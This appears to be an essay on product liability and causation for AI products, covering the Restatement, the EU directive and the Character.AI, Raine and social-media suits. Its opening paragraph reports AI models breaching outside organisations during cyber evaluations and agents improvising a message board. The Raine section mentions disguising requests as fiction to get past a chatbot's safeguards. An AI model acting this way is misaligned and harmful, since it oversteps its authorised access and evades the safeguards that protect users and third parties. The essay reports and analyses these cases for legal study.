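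Similar incidents elsewhere make it less likely that OpenAI's set-up was the whole explanation. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A correct configuration would presumably have kept the models away from those organisations, but this infers the result of a repair test without running one. To learn about the models' aims, investigators would have to rerun the evaluations in a safe copy of the test environment, with some targets clearly marked as out of bounds, and see whether the models attacked them anyway. METR also points to a UK AI Security Institute report in which another company's agents improvised a message board during cyber testing. That behaviour, at least, did not depend on OpenAI's training or software.

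## Design defects, malfunctions and misuse in product liability

If the patient in the late ambulance sues the navigation company, a court has to decide what explains the delay without being able to rerun the morning. In the United States, the best-known statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products liability appeared in 1998. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so a restatement isn't binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. The products liability volume divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

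### Faulty copies and faulty designs

A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it, according to the definition reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The court in effect runs a repair test by comparing the product that did the harm with one made correctly to the manufacturer's own design, regardless of how careful the engineers were. In case B, the patient would argue that the company designed its app to use current road closures but supplied one with a stale feed.

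A design defect can be present in every copy of a product. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the Restatement counts a design as defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff therefore needs a removal test that compares the product with a practical substitute. In case A, she could point to the rival app that never sends more than 150 cars an hour down a residential street. The company could reply that such a limit delays drivers too much, or just moves the jam to the next street.

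| Case | Likely claim | Comparison | Traffic in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shortcut preference alone | design defect | same app with a limit of 150 diverted cars | 250, clear |
| B, preference and stale feed | manufacturing defect | same app with a current feed | 200, clear |
| C, preference and false reports | design defect, with misuse as the defence | same app with a check that catches false reports | 200, clear |

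The plaintiff must prove both that a safer design existed and that it would have prevented her harm. On a morning when local traffic alone jams the street, the limit wouldn't have helped her. A commentary on the new rules, *Restatement Third, Torts*, explains that they leave causation to each state's own law. States generally start from the but-for test and make exceptions for overdetermined harms like case D.

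Trained models don't fit these categories well. Copies of a model are identical, so a chatbot that gives a terrible answer doesn't depart from its design the way a car with a cracked axle does. Its developers may have published rules about what it should say, and a lawyer could argue that those rules are the intended design. The court would then have to decide whether to judge the chatbot against the written rules or against the model as trained. The families in the two best-known chatbot cases have instead relied mainly on claims of defective design and missing warnings.

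### Inferring a defect from the accident

An accident can destroy the evidence of its cause. Suppose the steering of a week-old car locks on an empty road, and the fire afterwards leaves nothing to examine. Under the malfunction doctrine, in Section 3 of the Restatement, a court may infer that a defect caused the crash without knowing which defect. The accident has to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from something else, such as a bad repair or the driver's mistake.

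The plaintiff can argue from what usually causes such accidents and rule out other explanations, without running a repair test on any particular part. This works well for malfunctions. If the navigation app directed a driver down a boat ramp into a lake, few jurors would need to see the code to infer a malfunction. But an app that prefers shortcuts can jam a residential street without malfunctioning, so a jam by itself isn't evidence of a malfunction. A chatbot can also produce a harmful answer while running exactly as its developers released it. In such cases, the plaintiff has to find something wrong with the design.

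### Expectations instead of alternatives

Under the main test in the previous Restatement, from the 1960s, a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that the new Restatement rejected this test and that about half the states have dropped or restricted it. Those states prefer to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

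Supporters of the older test think it best reflects the plaintiff-friendly aims of product liability. It also spares an injured person the expense of hiring engineers to design a better product than the manufacturer's. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared* attacks the alternative-design rule as "a wish list from manufacturing America" and says that it leaves plaintiffs with a standard more restrictive than negligence. Some states never required plaintiffs to prove an alternative design. Steenson (1998) explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that such proof is not part of the plaintiff's initial case in Minnesota.

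Critics call the expectations test vague, outdated and easy for juries to misuse. It gives odd results for obvious dangers. A machine with an uncovered blade passes because it is as dangerous as it looks, even if a cheap guard would prevent injuries. The test is also hard to apply to new kinds of products. In 2023, for example, few parents had a settled idea of how a chatbot would behave towards an unhappy teenager.

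California lets plaintiffs prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if it caused the injury and the manufacturer can't show that its benefits outweigh its risks. California's Supreme Court later limited the expectations test to dangers that ordinary users can judge from everyday experience, which may exclude much of what happens inside software.

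The expectations test still requires a choice of baseline, but at a later step. A plaintiff who proves that the app was more dangerous than people expected must also show that an app as safe as they expected would have let the ambulance through, and to do that she has to describe such an app.

### Misuse and other people's acts

Someone who misuses a product and is injured can still have a valid claim, because the Restatement's design test concerns foreseeable risks and some misuse is easy to foresee. People stand on kitchen chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may well be defective, while one that collapses when used to prop up a car probably isn't. Unforeseeable misuse can therefore show that the product had no defect, or that the defect didn't cause the harm. Foreseeable misuse usually doesn't defeat the claim, though many states reduce the damages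 if the injured person was careless.

In case C, the commuter misused the app, and the patient did nothing wrong. The company would call the commuter's false reports an intervening cause, a later act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts are less willing to accept this excuse when the later act is what made the design risky. An app that takes traffic reports from anyone will sometimes receive false ones. The patient could concede that the street would have been clear if drivers had been honest, and add that it would also have been clear if the app had checked their reports against the speed of cars on the main road.

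OpenAI has used a defence of this kind in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended claims too. The argument about factual information is strongest if the gunman could easily have found the same facts elsewhere, because the chatbot's answers would then also fail the but-for test. It would be weaker if the plaintiffs could show that the chatbot did more than supply facts.

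### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.

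A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This is closer to the expectations test than to the alternative-design test, although "entitled" means that consumers' actual opinions don't decide the matter. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after release, and the needs of its intended users. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. So the patient in case A couldn't win just by pointing to the rival app with a limit, but she wouldn't need a rival app to bring her claim.

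Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something still within their control, such as a software update, a missing safety update or a related service. A related service is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The feed of road closures would probably count as one, so the navigation company could be liable in case B even if the feed was current on the day the driver installed the app.

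The directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, who must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But it requires courts to make some presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

- A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. It must do the same if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or during foreseeable use.
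- It must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly technical ones, and shows that what she can't prove is at least likely.

The presumption for an obvious malfunction works much like the American malfunction doctrine. The presumption for excessive difficulties could matter more in cases about AI, because a claimant can rarely rerun a company's model, but the company usually can. If the claimant shows that a defect probably caused the harm, the company has a strong reason to rerun the model and present the result in court. How much this helps will depend on which difficulties national judges consider excessive and how much evidence they require to find something likely.

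Under Article 13 of the directive, a company remains liable in full if a defect in its product and a third party's act together caused the damage. If the defect and the injured person's own fault together caused it, a court may reduce the award or refuse one. So in case C, the commuter's lies wouldn't reduce what a company with a defective app owed the patient, though they might reduce or defeat a claim by the commuter himself.

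According to DataGuidance, when an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly available from that moment. A chatbot that its developers released in 2025 and substantially altered in 2027 might therefore come under the new rules.

### A chatbot that claimed to be a person

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for conversations with artificial characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). A court deciding whether to dismiss a case takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order contains no findings about what the app did to Setzer.

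Garcia complained about what the characters had said to her son about sex and suicide. She also complained about the app's design, which didn't confirm users' ages, didn't let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The characters stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people. Each complaint implies an alternative, such as the same app with an age check, or with characters that admitted to being software.

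The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech. American courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products. But a Florida court had already held that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a Lyft driver before a crash. The District Court likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. It also said it wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

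The court connected the design with the death by writing that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this is a but-for claim about every defect on the list, and it is more plausible for some than for others. The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024, so an age check that only enforced that rating would have let a 14-year-old in. A filter on indecent content would have removed some of the conversations but might not have prevented his attachment to the character. Programming the characters to identify themselves as software might have weakened the attachment. But Garcia also alleged that a boy of his age couldn't understand that the character wasn't real, so it is less certain that such a disclaimer would have worked.

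Most of the other alleged evidence was about timing. He became withdrawn within a couple of months of starting, left his basketball team, and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. He exchanged messages with it moments before he died. If true, these allegations are good evidence that the app was involved, but they don't show what would have happened with a safer version. They also show how easily an investigator can miss a cause, since his therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media.

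The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia hadn't alleged a habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's use of technology. Such a claim does fail under Florida law if the plaintiff ignored an existing warning, much as it would for the man in Robertson's example who admits he wouldn't have read one. But the court found no rule that she had to describe her habits in the complaint. At that stage, it was enough for her to say she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger.

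The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether any feature caused the death. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that intermediate wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The order shows how a claim against a chatbot can survive a motion to dismiss, but the court had not yet reached the hardest causal questions.

### *Raine* and the defence of misuse

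Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They accuse the company of distributing a defective product that gave a minor detailed instructions for suicide, and of failing to warn parents (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Their lawyer also says that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its flattery and safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). No court has yet found these allegations to be true.

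*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a summary of the complaint by Orlins, a lawyer who sides with the family, reports that OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from a published list of content that the chatbot couldn't engage with. His use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold.

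This is a before-and-after comparison for one person. The rule change may have led him to talk to the chatbot more, or he may have become more unwell that winter for other reasons and talked to it more as a result. OpenAI's logs could help separate these explanations, because if the new rules had this effect, conversations with other distressed users should also have changed in February.

The alternative design is relatively easy to describe because OpenAI later adopted versions of it. Carrier Management (2025) lists controls that let parents limit teenagers' use and receive an alert if a teenager may be in distress. Thubron adds that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. These changes are good evidence that a safer design was feasible by late 2025, but weaker evidence that one was feasible in 2024. They also don't show that a safer design would have saved him.

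OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It attributes the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" and points out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It says the model directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards by disguising his intentions, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

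The user test favours OpenAI only superficially. If we replace Raine with someone who obeyed the terms of use, the conversations disappear, but we have then replaced a suicidal teenager with one who never mentions suicide. A company with millions of teenage users can expect some of them to be suicidal. OpenAI's claim that his use was unforeseeable is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its defence. A company that bans talk of self-harm and refers people to crisis support has plainly foreseen that users will bring it up. OpenAI's better argument is that Raine disguised his requests, though telling a chatbot that a dangerous question was for a story was already a well-known trick.

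The hundred referrals to help would be a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT should have made more of them, but a much weaker answer to a claim that it should have ended the conversation or alerted a parent. His earlier history is evidence of another cause, but both causes may have been necessary, and a vulnerable user may be exactly the kind of person a safer design would protect.

The case hasn't reached trial. In February, a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the San Francisco judge in charge had appointed the plaintiffs'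 lead lawyers.

### Endless feeds and other people's posts

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, of which Meta was to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. According to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, the software features at issue included Instagram's infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of the page, and YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The obvious alternative designs are a feed that ends and a player that starts the next video only when the user clicks.

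A federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors were therefore told they could hold the companies liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platforms' own design or operation. The negligent design or operation also had to be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only one. AEI objects that the plaintiff's lawyers dodged both Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech by treating the platforms as defective goods.

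Meta argued after the trial that the evidence tied the plaintiff's troubles to the content she saw. Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, gives messages, likes and photos as examples of that content. On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", in a passage quoted by Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

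Both sides can be partly right, because features and content can be jointly necessary, like the preference and the stale feed in case B. An endless feed would keep nobody awake without posts to look at. A removal test can still isolate the feature's contribution by making the feed end and leaving the posts unchanged. Suppose a girl looks at upsetting posts for one hour a day when the feed ends and for four when it doesn't. The endless feed accounts for the other three hours.

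Some harms depend on the content more than others. Almost any absorbing video could cause lost sleep, and the judge's phrase fits that complaint well, but the subject of the posts probably matters much more when the complaint is an eating disorder. Likes are harder to classify because other users supply them, but the platform decided to count them and display the total.

The companies can still appeal. Meta has said it expects the ruling to be overturned, and according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the companies may also argue that the evidence didn't show the features were a substantial factor. The next trial in Los Angeles, over similar claims by two teenagers, ended in settlements after jury selection had begun. One of the teenagers blamed Meta's apps for disordered eating, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*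 (2026). Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that the next test cases are due to start in March 2027 and that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every state and territory. The size of that settlement suggests that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but it isn't a finding that any feature caused harm.

### Proving what a different design would have done

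Some complaints use a baseline that makes causation too easy to show. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. The federal complaint, quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, alleges that this would not have happened "but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT". Even if true, that claim compares what happened with a life in which he never had the relationship. A design-defect claim needs a comparison with a ChatGPT that didn't validate delusions.

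The judge in that case, Richard Seeborg, also wrote that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's. A change in design might have prevented one death and not the other. The mother's death is the subject of a separate suit in state court. Seeborg's April 2026 ruling allowed both suits to continue and didn't decide what caused either death.

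Even with the right baseline, group statistics rarely settle a single case, as with Ann and the aspirin. Suppose a platform's own experiment finds serious sleep loss in 9% of teenagers with autoplay and 6% of those without it. The limits on the probability of causation put the chance that autoplay caused a particular girl's sleep loss between 33% and 100%, which isn't enough by itself to win her case. Her viewing history could help, for example if nearly everything she watched after midnight had started automatically. The company could respond that she stayed up just as late on nights when she switched autoplay off.

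Conversations with a chatbot are harder to reconstruct because each message depends on the ones before it. Suppose a retrained model had a 95% chance of giving an equivalent reply at each turn, independent of the other turns. The chance that the conversation would still be on its original course after 50 turns is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Once the model says something different, the log doesn't show how the user would have replied. An expert could use another model to simulate the user, but a jury would have good reason to doubt that it responded as a distressed 16-year-old would.

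Retraining also changes more than the behavior it targets. A model retrained to flatter less may refuse more or explain less, and two training runs with the same instructions can produce models that behave differently. So the parties might disagree about which retrained model counts as the alternative design before they could argue about what it would have said.

A rule outside the model is easier to test. An expert can run a filter over the old messages to find where it would first have ended the conversation. This doesn't show whether the user would then have talked to somebody, rephrased the request or opened a different chatbot. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such cases, and that the claims will depend heavily on the facts.

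If the proposed alternative is an alert to parents, the court also has to imagine what the parents would have done. They can testify about this, but grieving parents will naturally believe that they would have acted, so their earlier conduct may be better evidence. Sewell Setzer's parents had sent him to a therapist and confiscated his phone even though they did not know about the chatbot, so they would very probably have responded to a warning about it. It is less certain that their response would have been enough, because he found the phone five days later.
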